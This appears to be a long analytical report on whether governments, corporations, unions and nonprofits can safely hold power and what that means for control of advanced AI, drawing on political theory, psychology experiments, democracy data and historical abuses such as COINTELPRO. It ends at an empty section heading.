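# Whether corporations, governments, unions and nonprofits can safely hold power, and what the answer means for advanced AI

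## What power is and who holds advanced AI now

Corporations, governments, labour unions and nonprofits all hold power over people, and each kind of institution has at some time misused it. Political writers have asked for centuries what restrains such institutions and whether any of them could safely hold power without restraint. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because a few organisations train systems to do work that used to require skilled people, and some expect to build systems that can do most of that work. Controlling such systems could bring a great deal of power, so it matters whether control belongs to a private company, a state, a charity, several of these together, or anyone with a good enough computer.

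### Power over people and power to do things

The best-known definition of power is the German sociologist Max Weber's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) as "the probability that one actor within a social relationship" can "carry out his own will despite resistance". In the fuller quotation on the website Social Theory Applied, Weber adds that the basis of this probability doesn't matter. By this definition, a landlord who can evict a tenant, a general whose troops obey him and a priest whose congregation fears hell all have power, and the more likely they are to get their way, the more power they have. The American political scientist Robert Dahl later said more simply that A has power over B to the extent that A can make B act differently than B otherwise would.

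Other thinkers use "power" to mean the ability to do things. Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, described it as the means a person has now of getting some good later, and Hannah Arendt, in the twentieth, as the human ability to act together. Philosophers call this sense power-to, as distinct from power-over, and they still dispute whether power-over is only a special case of power-to. A town hospital that learns to cure a disease can gain power-to without gaining power-over, and nobody need be worse off for it. But if it is the only hospital for two hundred miles, and its managers decide who gets the cure, it also has power over its patients.

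The sociologist Michael Mann makes a similar distinction between collective power, which people gain by working together, and distributive power, which some people exercise over others. In *The Sources of Social Power*, he credits the growth of collective power with a rise in world population from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010, and with a doubling of the average lifespan. He also thinks that most real relationships involve both kinds of power. Workers and employers, for example, fight over wages but need each other to make anything. Most of the hopes people have for AI, such as cures, cheaper goods and faster science, concern collective power, while the worry about who should hold AI concerns distributive power.

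In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber's definition of power to mean an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. The political theorist Steven Lukes adds that an actor can have this ability without ever using it. A government that could jail its critics has that power even in years when it jails no one. We can therefore infer less from a power holder's clean record than it might seem.

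People misuse power when they use it against those it is meant to serve, or to escape the limits under which others granted it. A police chief who arrests his cousin's business rivals misuses power, and so does an elected president who cancels the next election. A restraint is anything that deters or prevents misuse. Some restraints are inherited and were never designed, such as a king's need for soldiers who are willing to march. People created others on purpose, such as courts, audits and elections, which are usually called checks. A check lets one party see, question or stop what another party does.

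### Where power comes from

Mann traces power to four sources, each with its own kind of organisation. Ideological power rests on the need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, calls the Catholic Church its most prominent holder in history, because the Church won loyalty and money with its answers about death, guilt and the purpose of life. Economic power comes from control over how people produce and exchange goods, as when an employer decides whom to hire. Military power is organised violence, and a guerrilla army can have it without governing anything. Political power is the regulation of a territory, which in a medieval kingdom meant little more than settling disputes, issuing coins and controlling trade across the border.

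A holder of one kind of power can often turn it into another. Domhoff, a sociologist who studies the American power structure, describes how European merchants from the twelfth century onwards wanted protection from bandits and petty rulers as their trade spread, so they lent kings money to raise larger armies. The merchants' economic power became military power in the king's hands, and the state grew with it. Mann's scheme separates military from political power, which Schroeder, in the *Introduction* to a book of essays on Mann, calls contentious because most theorists treat the army as one arm of the state. Domhoff defends the separation partly because armies usually stand apart from other state institutions, even when the state officially controls them, and this allows generals to overthrow governments. That seems a good reason for anyone interested in the misuse of power to treat the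 two as separate.

Power is concentrated when a few people can make the decisions that matter and the rest cannot stop them. The world today is very unequal, but it is some way from that. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the wealth of the three richest men at around $1 trillion and the number of people in countries without free and fair elections at almost six billion. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

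Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to disempower most people severely, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. The last condition is hard to meet, since regimes have often changed course when a leader died or rivals pushed him out. The order Stead and Hobbs describe would outlast such events.

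### Leaving and complaining

People who are unhappy with an organisation can resist it in two basic ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. His book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) is about how managers discover that their organisation is getting worse. Exit means that customers stop buying or members leave, and management has to look for the cause because revenue or membership falls. Voice means that people stay and say what is wrong, to the managers or in public. A driver who thinks that a carmaker sells dangerous cars can buy from another firm, or join other owners in pressing the carmaker to build safer ones.

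Exit, or leaving, is usually easier than voice, or complaining, where an alternative exists, but managers who see sales drop may not learn why. Complaining tells them the reason but takes more time and nerve. Exit also weakens voice, because the people who leave are no longer there to complain. How useful each is depends on the institution. Shoppers rely mostly on exit and citizens mostly on voice, because changing countries is far harder than changing brands. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Tufts University's short summary of the book, treats the loss of both options as a sign of oppression. In Weber's terms, an institution whose people can neither leave nor complain meets very little resistance.

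### Four kinds of institution

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own shares in it, and most corporations exist to make money for their shareholders. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders can also vote the directors out, though a founder who holds shares with extra votes may be able to block this.

A government makes and enforces rules in a territory and claims the sole right to use force there or let others use it. In a democracy, voters choose the leaders and can remove them at elections, and between elections a legislature can usually remove them by impeachment or a vote of no confidence. In an autocracy, ordinary people have no effective formal way to remove the ruler, and in practice the threat to him comes from his own generals and party colleagues.

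A union is an association of workers that bargains with employers over pay and working conditions. Members elect its officers, directly or through delegates, and can vote them out.

A nonprofit may earn money but may not distribute its surplus to owners. It must spend the money on a stated purpose, such as medical research or relieving poverty. A board of directors or trustees governs it. In some nonprofits, members elect the board. In many others, the board chooses its own successors, and outsiders can remove board members only through a court or a public regulator, normally after serious wrongdoing.

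### Models, weights and hardware

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers set up a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers instead of writing the model's rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the outputs are good. The finished numbers are called the model's weights, or parameters. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model. An AI system includes the model and the parts around it, such as standing instructions and databases that the model can search.

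The hardware consists of specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Developers need them both to train a model and to run it for users. The difference between weights and chips matters for control, because a thief can copy weights in secret and leave the original in place, whereas chips are physical goods that somebody has to manufacture, ship and power.

Most users never have the model's weights or the computers that run it. They send text over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents and get text back, and the developer can cut them off. Some developers instead publish the weights of their models. Anyone with the hardware can run or alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall them.

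In this report, advanced AI means AI that can do most of the work for which institutions now need skilled people. The term includes systems that developers expect to build but have not yet built. The best systems of late 2026 do a growing share of that work, much of it under human supervision. Their owners therefore matter both for the power they have now and because they are the most likely to control the more capable systems that follow.

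### Who holds the most capable systems

A handful of companies hold the most advanced AI models. The most prominent are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, and they keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves. A few companies also dominate the hardware, though they are mostly different ones. According to Stead and Hobbs, chips from the American designer NVIDIA made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. Google stands out because it both trains leading models and owns a large share of the machines. A developer without its own data centres has to rent computing capacity, possibly from a competitor.

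These companies have models that the public can't use. They use some only internally, and offer others to selected customers, either before a public release or instead of one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use the term internal deployment for a system that only its developer can use. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They predicted that developers would use their most advanced systems internally first, and might only ever use some of them internally.

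Stix and colleagues gave two reasons why AI companies might keep their best models for internal use. First, researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that can do research is worth more to the company when used internally than when sold, and it helps a leading company extend its lead. Second, secrecy makes it harder for competitors to know what the company can do. This was a forecast, and Stix and colleagues conceded that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally. 80,000 Hours says that companies already deploy some models without releasing them. At any given moment, it is mostly the developers who know how large the gap is between the best private model and the best public one.

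It is less clear how much power over others this gives AI developers. Mann argues that science has created great techniques of power but usually put them at the service of somebody else. His example is nuclear physics, which came under the control of economic, political and military power holders. AI developers are better placed than the physicists were, because they own what they make and sell access to it. But they depend on chips from other firms and on states that can tax, regulate or seize them. Weber's test of power is what happens when someone resists. By that test, the developers' power to do things is plainly large and growing, but their power over a determined government is still mostly untested.

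### Two meanings of "safe"

People often mean different things by "safely" when they argue about whether a corporation, government, union or nonprofit can safely hold power on the scale that advanced AI might bring. On the strict reading, an institution is safe if it could have great power, with no outside checks, and still pose little risk of grave misuse. On the comparative reading, an institution is safe enough if grave misuse is less likely or less harmful in its hands than in the hands of anyone else who might realistically hold the power.

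The same institution can fail on the strict reading and still be the best choice on the comparative one. Many people believe that no government should command an army without courts, elections and a free press to restrain it, yet would much rather have an elected government command the army than a private company. Their preference depends on those restraints working, which is harder to count on if AI can replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler now needs. Even if every candidate fails on the strict reading, the comparative choice remains, because someone will hold the power.

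## The argument that no institution can safely hold unchecked power

Many political writers have concluded that no institution is safe in the strict sense, with great power and no outside checks. None of the five best-known claims on the subject makes the whole case, but together they form an argument:

1. The people who run institutions make mistakes, and some of them serve themselves. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), therefore endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave.
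2. People with power keep extending it until they meet a limit. The French political philosopher Montesquieu wrote this in 1748, in the book of *The Spirit of the Laws* entitled *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty*.
3. Holding power tends to make people worse. The historian Lord Acton claimed this in 1887, in a letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*.
4. Written limits do not enforce themselves. James Madison, in *The Federalist 48* (1788), called them "parchment barriers".
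5. So other people must have both the power and the motive to stop whoever holds power. This is the conclusion of Madison, in *The Federalist 51*, published five days later.

If the argument is sound, every institution fails the strict test, because every institution needs somebody outside it who can say no.

### What each writer claimed

Hume found it strange that the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave could be "true in politics" but "false in fact", and he explained it by how people behave in groups. A man who would be ashamed to cheat for himself will do it for his party, because the party will praise him. And where an assembly decides by majority, self-interest has to sway only the majority for the whole body to act as if it had no honest members. The claims about greed and corruption concern individuals, and Hume adds reasons to expect a board or a parliament to behave worse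 than the people in it.

Honest leaders can also do great harm. Thomas Jefferson, the third American president, wrote that he did not accuse judges of bad intentions, but that someone must stop even an honest error if it leads to public ruin.

Montesquieu's best example of unlimited power comes from early Rome. The common people sensibly wanted fixed laws, so that judgments would no longer depend on a magistrate's whim. The Romans chose ten men for their knowledge of civil affairs, suspended the appointment of all other magistrates, and gave the ten complete authority while they wrote the laws. The ten then convened neither the senate nor the people, and Rome fell under a tyranny as cruel as that of its last king.

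But Montesquieu appeals to "constant experience" without counting cases, and Hume had already described an exception. The British House of Commons controlled the state's money and could have taken all its other powers, but it didn't. Hume thought this was because the king had many paid offices to give away, so enough members did better by leaving the crown its powers. So the Commons was limited by its members' private interests rather than by a constitution. Montesquieu's claim is more plausible if "limit" includes restraints of that kind.

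Acton made his claim that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" in a dispute with Mandell Creighton over whether historians should presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton had criticised Creighton's history of the papacy in a journal that Creighton himself edited. According to First Things' *Power and corruption*, Creighton printed the review but objected in private. Acton, a Catholic, wanted historians to presume wrongdoing by the powerful, and to presume it more strongly the more power they had held, because the law had seldom held them to account while they lived.

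His evidence was a list of rulers and churchmen he thought wicked, but some may have been wicked before they had any power. In a passage reproduced by Eliohs, an online library of historical writing, the historian Herbert Butterfield noted that if power corrupts, that might excuse a bad ruler as easily as condemn him. This is a problem for a historian assigning blame, but not for someone designing an institution, who can take it to mean that replacing the ruler may not help.

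Madison took his evidence from the American states. Virginia's constitution required the legislature, the executive and the courts to be separate. But the legislature controlled the pay of judges and executive officers, and in some cases whether they kept their jobs. Jefferson, a former governor, remarked of the legislature that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". He reported that it went on to decide cases that belonged to the courts and got into the habit of directing the executive.

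In Pennsylvania, a Council of Censors checked whether officials had followed the state constitution. In 1783 and 1784, it found that legislators had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, had violated the right to trial by jury, and had changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed. Madison conceded that the recent war explained some of these violations. He was also campaigning for a new federal constitution and chose examples that supported his case. Still, both parties on the Council agreed on most of the facts, and two states had broken clear written rules within a few years of adopting them.

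Madison's remedy was to give each branch of government the means to resist the others and its members a personal reason to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. So the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not depend on them for pay. Montesquieu thought that Venice's separate bodies for making laws, carrying them out and judging cases amounted to almost a single power, because nobles from the same class filled all three. Madison added that people use rival interests as a safeguard in private affairs as well as public ones, so the argument also applies to companies, unions and charities.

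### Who has the last word?

If everyone with power needs someone who can stop them, then whoever can stop them needs the same check. The branches of government in Madison's design partly avoid this problem by checking one another. But when they disagree about what the constitution means, someone has to settle the dispute.

In September 1820, Jefferson replied to William Jarvis, who had sent him a book that gave judges the final say. *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to William C. Jarvis* contains his statement that he knew "no safe depository of the ultimate powers of the society, but the people themselves". If the people lacked the judgment to use those powers well, he wrote, the remedy was to educate them. In the full letter, published by Monticello, the museum at his former home, he argued that judges were as honest as other men "and not more so". They had the same passions for party and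 power, they served for life, and voters could not remove them. He believed that the members of any single tribunal with the final say would become despots in time, whoever they were.

Jefferson's answer gives the people the power to dismiss officials who exceed their authority, which is a more limited exception than it may seem to the rule that nobody can safely hold unchecked power. Montesquieu thought ordinary citizens were incapable of carrying out public business but quite capable of choosing who should. Madison called dependence on the people the "primary" control on government, but he thought the people needed restraint too, because he feared that a majority might oppress a minority. He hoped that a large country would contain too many different interests for an unjust majority to form easily.

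How well elections check power also depends on how closely voters watch. In an 1816 letter, *Thomas Jefferson, to Samuel Kercheval*, Jefferson noted that Connecticut had chosen its judges every six months for nearly two centuries and had hardly ever replaced one. He took this as proof that frequent elections kept judges honest. But the record would look much the same if voters had not been paying attention.

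### Why people with power misuse it

Suppose a mayor gives city contracts to his friends. Perhaps years of deference have led him to believe the rules don't apply to him. Perhaps he ran for mayor to enrich his friends. Or perhaps he is an ordinary man whose friends pay for his campaigns, and any successor would face the same temptation.

Power can change its holder, attract people who already mean to misuse it, and give ordinary people an incentive to misuse it. These problems have different remedies. Term limits may help against a slow change of character, and screening candidates carefully may keep out crooks. If the problem is the incentive, the city has to change how it awards contracts, because a new mayor will soon behave like the old one.

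We can't tell from Acton's wicked popes and kings whether power corrupted them or whether corrupt people were more likely to seek it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues addressed part of this problem by assigning power at random, so that people who wanted it were no more likely to get it.

In their first experiment, 162 students at a Swiss business school became leaders and divided money between themselves and anonymous followers in the same room. By default a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up 10 points to raise a follower's pay by 20, or take 50 extra points at a total cost to the followers of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which paid them 150 extra and cost the followers 180 in total. Some had one follower and others had three. The researchers estimated how likely leaders in each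 position were to choose a selfish option:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In a second experiment, the researchers first asked participants what a responsible leader would do. About 97% rejected the selfish choice, and the researchers told everyone the result. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions. After five rounds, 72 of them, picked at random, got two more followers, and after ten rounds they also got the more lucrative selfish option. Among leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 47% of those with little power never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty began less selfishly, but power still affected them. The effect was stronger in leaders with more testosterone.

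These differences are large, and real money was at stake, but they do not quite show that power changed anyone. When a leader with three followers took the 50 points, each follower lost 20 points, whereas a single follower lost 60, so the same choice may have felt less cruel to leaders with three followers. The fourth option also paid more. In the second experiment, the estimated chance that a powerful leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, and then to 39% with the lucrative option. Among the other leaders it stayed between 13% and 15%. Most of the increase came when the rewards of selfishness went up, which fits the incentive explanation at least as well as Acton's. The leaders were also business students aged about 21 playing for about an hour's wages, in circumstances very different from those of a cabinet or a boardroom.

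Evidence that power changes how people think is weaker. Bendahan and colleagues suggested, citing a well-known experiment, that powerful people become worse at seeing matters from others' point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that experiment, in 2016, which failed. Many psychologists have studied power by asking people to remember having it or by showing them words associated with it. In the first two studies of *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern*, neither method made participants feel significantly more powerful or care less about their reputations.

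*Replications of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* reports that, some forty years after David Kipnis published his 1972 experiment on managers, none of the leading researchers its author asked knew of a published replication. Psychologists have also struggled to replicate the related finding that winning a contest makes people cheat. The original study's main experiment had only 43 participants, and a team that tested 252 people in its first attempt reports in Medical Xpress (2022) that it failed twice to find the effect.

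Acton may still be right that power corrupts popes and presidents, but experiments can't test this because nobody can assign people to those offices at random. Madison's argument for checks on power doesn't depend on Acton's claim, because even leaders whose character never changes need someone to stop them if enough of them take what they can get.

### Good holders and correctable holders

Good character is not enough when power lasts, because even a small yearly risk of misuse accumulates. Suppose, using an invented number, that an institution has a 1% chance of gravely misusing its power each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. Its chance of getting through 50 years without grave misuse is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one grave misuse is about 39%.

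The harm depends on whether anyone can correct the institution. If nobody can, and the misuse continues once it starts, people will live under it for about 11 of the 50 years on average. Choosing a more trustworthy holder, with half the yearly risk (0.5%), reduces this to about six years. If outsiders can end each misuse within a year, the average is only half a year, even with the original institution. Real risks are not constant, and a good ruler may be safe for decades before a bad one succeeds him. Because the people who grant lasting power cannot know who will inherit it, they have another reason to care whether outsiders can remove the holder.

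### What follows from the argument

If no institution is safe without checks, none should have great power without them. People sometimes draw two further conclusions that do not follow from this.

Some institutions can be more dangerous than others even if none can safely hold unchecked power. Montesquieu believed that everyone with power tends to abuse it, but he still ranked governments. He thought the Turkish sultan's was the most oppressive because the sultan made the laws, enforced them and judged cases. He called most European kingdoms moderate because their kings left the judging to their subjects. The argument leaves open how governments, corporations, unions and nonprofits compare, which depends on their actual restraints and records.

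It would also be a mistake to conclude that no one should hold power. Madison wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be made to control itself. Without a government, he thought, the strong would prey on the weak. In a 2026 essay, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues that the American founders wanted to prevent too much concentration of power rather than all concentration, and that the most radical decentralisation is probably the wrong answer to advanced AI as well. He is right about Madison, but his employer would presumably keep a good deal of power under such an arrangement, so his view of the right balance deserves some suspicion.

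### Paralysis and distrust

Some critics object that an institution surrounded by checks cannot act. Montesquieu admitted that three powers able to block one another should naturally come to a standstill, but replied that events force them to move together. That is too hopeful, as he seems to have known. He thought the Roman tribunes had done "infinite mischief" because they could halt the executive as well as legislation. He wanted one person to run the executive so that it could act quickly, and he would not let the legislature stop that person's actions. The legislature could examine afterwards how ministers had carried out the laws, and could punish them.

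A veto can also be misused, like any other power. Madison worried that an executive with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might use it treacherously in a crisis. So the objection is a good one against giving many people the power to block every decision, but it is much weaker against audits, published records and regular elections, which let an institution act and hold it accountable afterward. These checks come too late when the harm is irreversible, so delay is most justified for decisions that could cause such harm, such as starting a war.

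The other common objection is that distrust discourages good conduct. If we treat officials as knaves, decent people may resent it and do only what the rules demand, or stay out of public office. The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave*, an essay on Hume's maxim, stresses that conscience and good character restrain people even where they could get away with dishonesty. Hume would have agreed, since he called honour "a great check upon mankind" and credited the Commons' "honest and disinterested" members, along with the offices the king could grant, with keeping the Commons from seizing all power. A constitution that drove such people away would lose a check it needs.

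Neither Hume nor Madison measured how often checks have this effect, and it probably depends on how people apply them. Auditing a single official implies suspicion of that person, which auditing every department avoids. Honour also restrains people more when others can see what they do. The leaders in the Swiss experiments were anonymous, and many broke a standard that they had endorsed shortly before. If their followers had known who they were, some would probably have behaved better, and the honest leaders would have been no worse off.

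## Governments: elections, divided powers and the need for obedience

A government can lawfully tax people, jail them and send them to war, so it can do more harm than a company, a union or a charity when nothing holds it back. In a democracy, voters can remove the leaders, and a legislature and courts can block them between elections. Every government also depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who may refuse to cooperate. Voters and courts mostly can't restrain a dictator, but he still needs officials to collect taxes and soldiers to shoot demonstrators.

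### Killings by governments

The American political scientist R. J. Rummel tried to count the people whom governments murdered in the twentieth century. He called such killing democide, a term that covers genocide, political massacres, deaths in labour camps, and famines that he thought a government had intended, but not deaths in battle. Rummel's *Death by Government* (1994) puts the total at 169,198,000. It attributes about three-quarters of these deaths to the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany and the Chinese Nationalists, none of which needed to win a free election to stay in power.

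Rummel used other people's figures, from more than 8,000 reports of killings. For each episode he set a low and a high estimate and chose a value in between, then added up the results. He gave the total to the nearest thousand, but admitted that some of the numbers in it, such as those for Mexico, were little better than guesses.

He later raised his total for the century from 174 million to 262 million. His website, *20th Century Democide*, attributes 38 million of the increase to the Chinese famine of 1958–1962, from which he had previously counted no deaths, and 50 million to European colonies, for which he had counted 870,000. In a message reproduced in Marginal Revolution's blog post *Democide* (2005), he explains that two books, one of them a family memoir, changed his mind about Mao's responsibility for the famine.

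Harff, a genocide scholar who reviewed *Death by Government* critically, contrasts Rummel's definition with the narrower definition of genocide, which would give a much smaller total. Rummel's figures are too rough to serve as measurements. But even half of his original total would be more than 80 million people, and only a very large error would change which kind of government killed most of them.

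The colonies complicate the claim that elections prevent such killing. Britain, France and Belgium had elected parliaments while they ruled their empires, but most people in those empires could not vote in the parliamentary elections.

### Removal by voters

An election can remove a bad government only if voters find out what it has done and have someone else to vote for. Officials must also count the votes honestly, and the losers must leave office. They are more likely to leave if they expect soldiers and civil servants to obey the winner.

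A ruling party can interfere with most of this without abolishing elections. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution alone. Orbán used this majority to reshape the courts, the state media and the electoral system, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). By 2025, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates democracy in every country, classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections that are not free and fair enough to make it a democracy.

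Voters still removed Orbán in April 2026, after 16 years in power. He lost to Péter Magyar, a former insider in his own party, and conceded the same night. RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban* gives Magyar's party 53.6% of the vote with nearly all ballots counted. Under the electoral system Orbán had reshaped, that won 138 of 199 seats, or 69%. Magyar promised to restore independent institutions, but those seats let him amend the constitution as freely as Orbán could.

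Hungary's election went against a global trend toward autocracy. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Because many countries are close to the line, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. About 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies, and only 7% in liberal democracies, where courts and a legislature also constrain the executive and the law protects individual rights. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

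Elections have stopped the decline in some places. In 2023, voters in Poland removed a government that had been weakening democracy for eight years, and in 2024 voters in Botswana ended nearly six decades of rule by the same party. But Poland's new government has found some of its predecessor's changes hard to undo. In Zambia, voters removed an autocratic president in 2021, but his successor's government later began restricting the press and other freedoms. V-Dem again classes the country as an autocracy, though a borderline one.

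### How many people a leader has to please

Voters can restrain a leader only if the leader needs their support. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) develops this idea into selectorate theory, which describes every political system with two numbers. S, the selectorate, is the number of people with a formal say in choosing the leader. W, the winning coalition, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a two-candidate election with a million voters, S is a million and W is just over half a million. In a military regime, S might be 50 senior officers and W 15.

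A leader can spend money on public goods that benefit everyone, such as fair courts and national defence, or on private rewards for her backers, such as bribes and monopolies. Suppose she has $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 10 backers, she could instead give each of them $100, and they would prefer the cash. If she needs 100, she could give them only $10 each, and they would prefer the public good. The two options are equally attractive at 50 backers. The leader who needs 100 backers is no more virtuous than the one who needs 10, and serves the public only because she can't afford large enough bribes.

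The size of W relative to S also matters. Suppose W is 10 and a rival offers each of the leader's backers $100 to switch sides. Once in office, the rival can choose any 10 members of the selectorate as his coalition, whether or not they helped him. A backer who switches has a one-in-two chance of a place in the coalition if S is 20, but only a one-in-a-hundred chance if S is 1,000.

We can put a rough price on the loyalty this produces. Say that each backer looks six years ahead, and that the leader pays him g dollars a year. Staying is worth 6g. Switching is worth $100 in the first year, plus a chance of W/S of receiving g in each of the other five, assuming the rival would pay his backers the same. So the leader keeps her backers if

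g ≥ 100 / (6 − 5 × W/S)

This comes to about $29 a year when S is 20 and about $17 when S is 1,000. In the second case she keeps more than $800 of her $1,000 each year, and even her backers get less than the $20 that the public good would have given them. The published model has no final year and gives less weight to later payments, but its logic is the same. It suggests why a dictator might want a mass party or a sham election with millions of voters. The members of his inner circle know that a large selectorate makes them easy to replace.

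In a democracy, the winning coalition (W) is large, which makes bribery expensive. It is also about half of the selectorate (S), so a supporter who switches sides risks little.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. In a 2003 book, its creators reported that countries with larger winning coalitions had better policies on many measures. But most of these countries are democracies, which also tend to have other advantages, such as a free press and independent courts. To separate the effect of W from the rest of democracy, the researchers first removed from each country's democracy score whatever W and S could predict, and then controlled for the remainder. Clarke and Stone (2006) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that this method attributes to W any effect that could be due to either W or democracy, exactly as if the researchers had ignored democracy.

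Clarke and Stone then repeated the analyses with the ordinary democracy score. Most of the important findings disappeared, and the one on government spending reversed. The theory predicts that governments with larger coalitions spend more. In the original analysis, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with an increase in spending of 2.3% of GDP, but in the corrected analysis it was associated with a decrease of 4.5% of GDP.

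The theory's creators accepted the criticism of their method in 2008 but maintained that W predicts how leaders divide their spending between public goods and private rewards. If Clarke and Stone are right, enlarging the group a leader has to please may not be enough without the other things that usually come with democracy.

Time in office may matter too. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) found in *Political Life Cycles* that the longer leaders stay, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide and the larger the share of benefits they give as private rewards. That is an argument for term limits, but the effect was smaller than that of coalition size, and two of the three researchers helped create the theory they were testing.

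### Legislatures and courts

Between elections, a legislature can refuse money, question ministers and in some cases remove them, and a court can declare an order illegal. Neither commands troops, so both depend on officials to treat their decisions as binding. Legislators must also want to use their powers. Madison expected ambition to set the branches against one another, but when one party controls both the legislature and the executive, an ambitious legislator may do better by helping the president.

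Nord and colleagues think this happened in the United States in 2025. Their score for how well Congress constrains the president, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in more than a century. The score for the courts fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. President Trump signed 225 executive orders that year, while Congress, which his party controlled, passed 49 laws, most of them minor. His administration cancelled or redirected spending Congress had approved, and he dismissed the independent inspectors of at least 17 agencies. Opponents filed hundreds of lawsuits. When the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs in early 2026, he imposed a new one under a different law.

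These scores come from experts' judgments, and Nord and colleagues write about Trump with open alarm. A legislature may also leave a president alone because its members, whom voters elected, agree with him. But agreement about policy makes it hard to explain why Congress would accept the dismissal of inspectors, which also makes it harder for Congress to learn what agencies do. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, but it rated the 2024 elections free and fair.

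Congress has overlooked serious abuses before. Between 1956 and 1971, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran secret programmes known as COINTELPRO to disrupt political groups, including the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and encouraged violence between rival groups. In 1964, the FBI sent Martin Luther King recordings from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

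Activists, rather than Congress, uncovered this when they burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent the files they found to newspapers. The FBI ended the programmes the next month. In 1975 the Senate finally set up a committee, under Senator Frank Church of Idaho, with the power to demand documents and testimony from the intelligence agencies.

The Church Committee's final report, published in 1976, described abuses at several agencies. FBI headquarters had approved more than 2,000 COINTELPRO actions. The Central Intelligence Agency had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, and the Internal Revenue Service had started files on more than 11,000 people and groups, often for political reasons. The abuses had continued under presidents of both parties, and the committee also blamed Congress for asking so few questions. Congress then set up permanent committees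 to oversee the intelligence agencies, and in 1978 it passed a law that generally required a court order for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the country.

A democracy's police spent fifteen years sabotaging lawful politics, and its legislature later forced them to hand over the proof and published much of it. Few, if any, parliaments in dictatorships have done that to the secret police. But the Senate acted four years after the programmes ended and seven years after King's death, and it might never have acted without the burglars, because legislators can investigate only what they have some reason to suspect.

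### How dictators lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted the authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish how it happened for 303 of them:

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by regime insiders (coup) | 205 | 68% |
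| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "coup" for removal by any insider, including party colleagues, so his figure covers more than military coups. It includes the Soviet leadership's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964.

Insiders do restrain dictators, but mostly for their own benefit. A general who overthrows the president to get a larger share of the oil money does nothing for the people who have no share. The restraint can also disappear. Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can check him only while their threat to remove him is believable. If he takes power from them gradually and they hesitate to rebel, he may eventually have too much for them to stop him. Stalin reached that point and ruled until he died of a stroke. Saddam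 Hussein was brought down by foreign troops and Muammar Gaddafi by an uprising, not by their inner circles.

### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers who refuse

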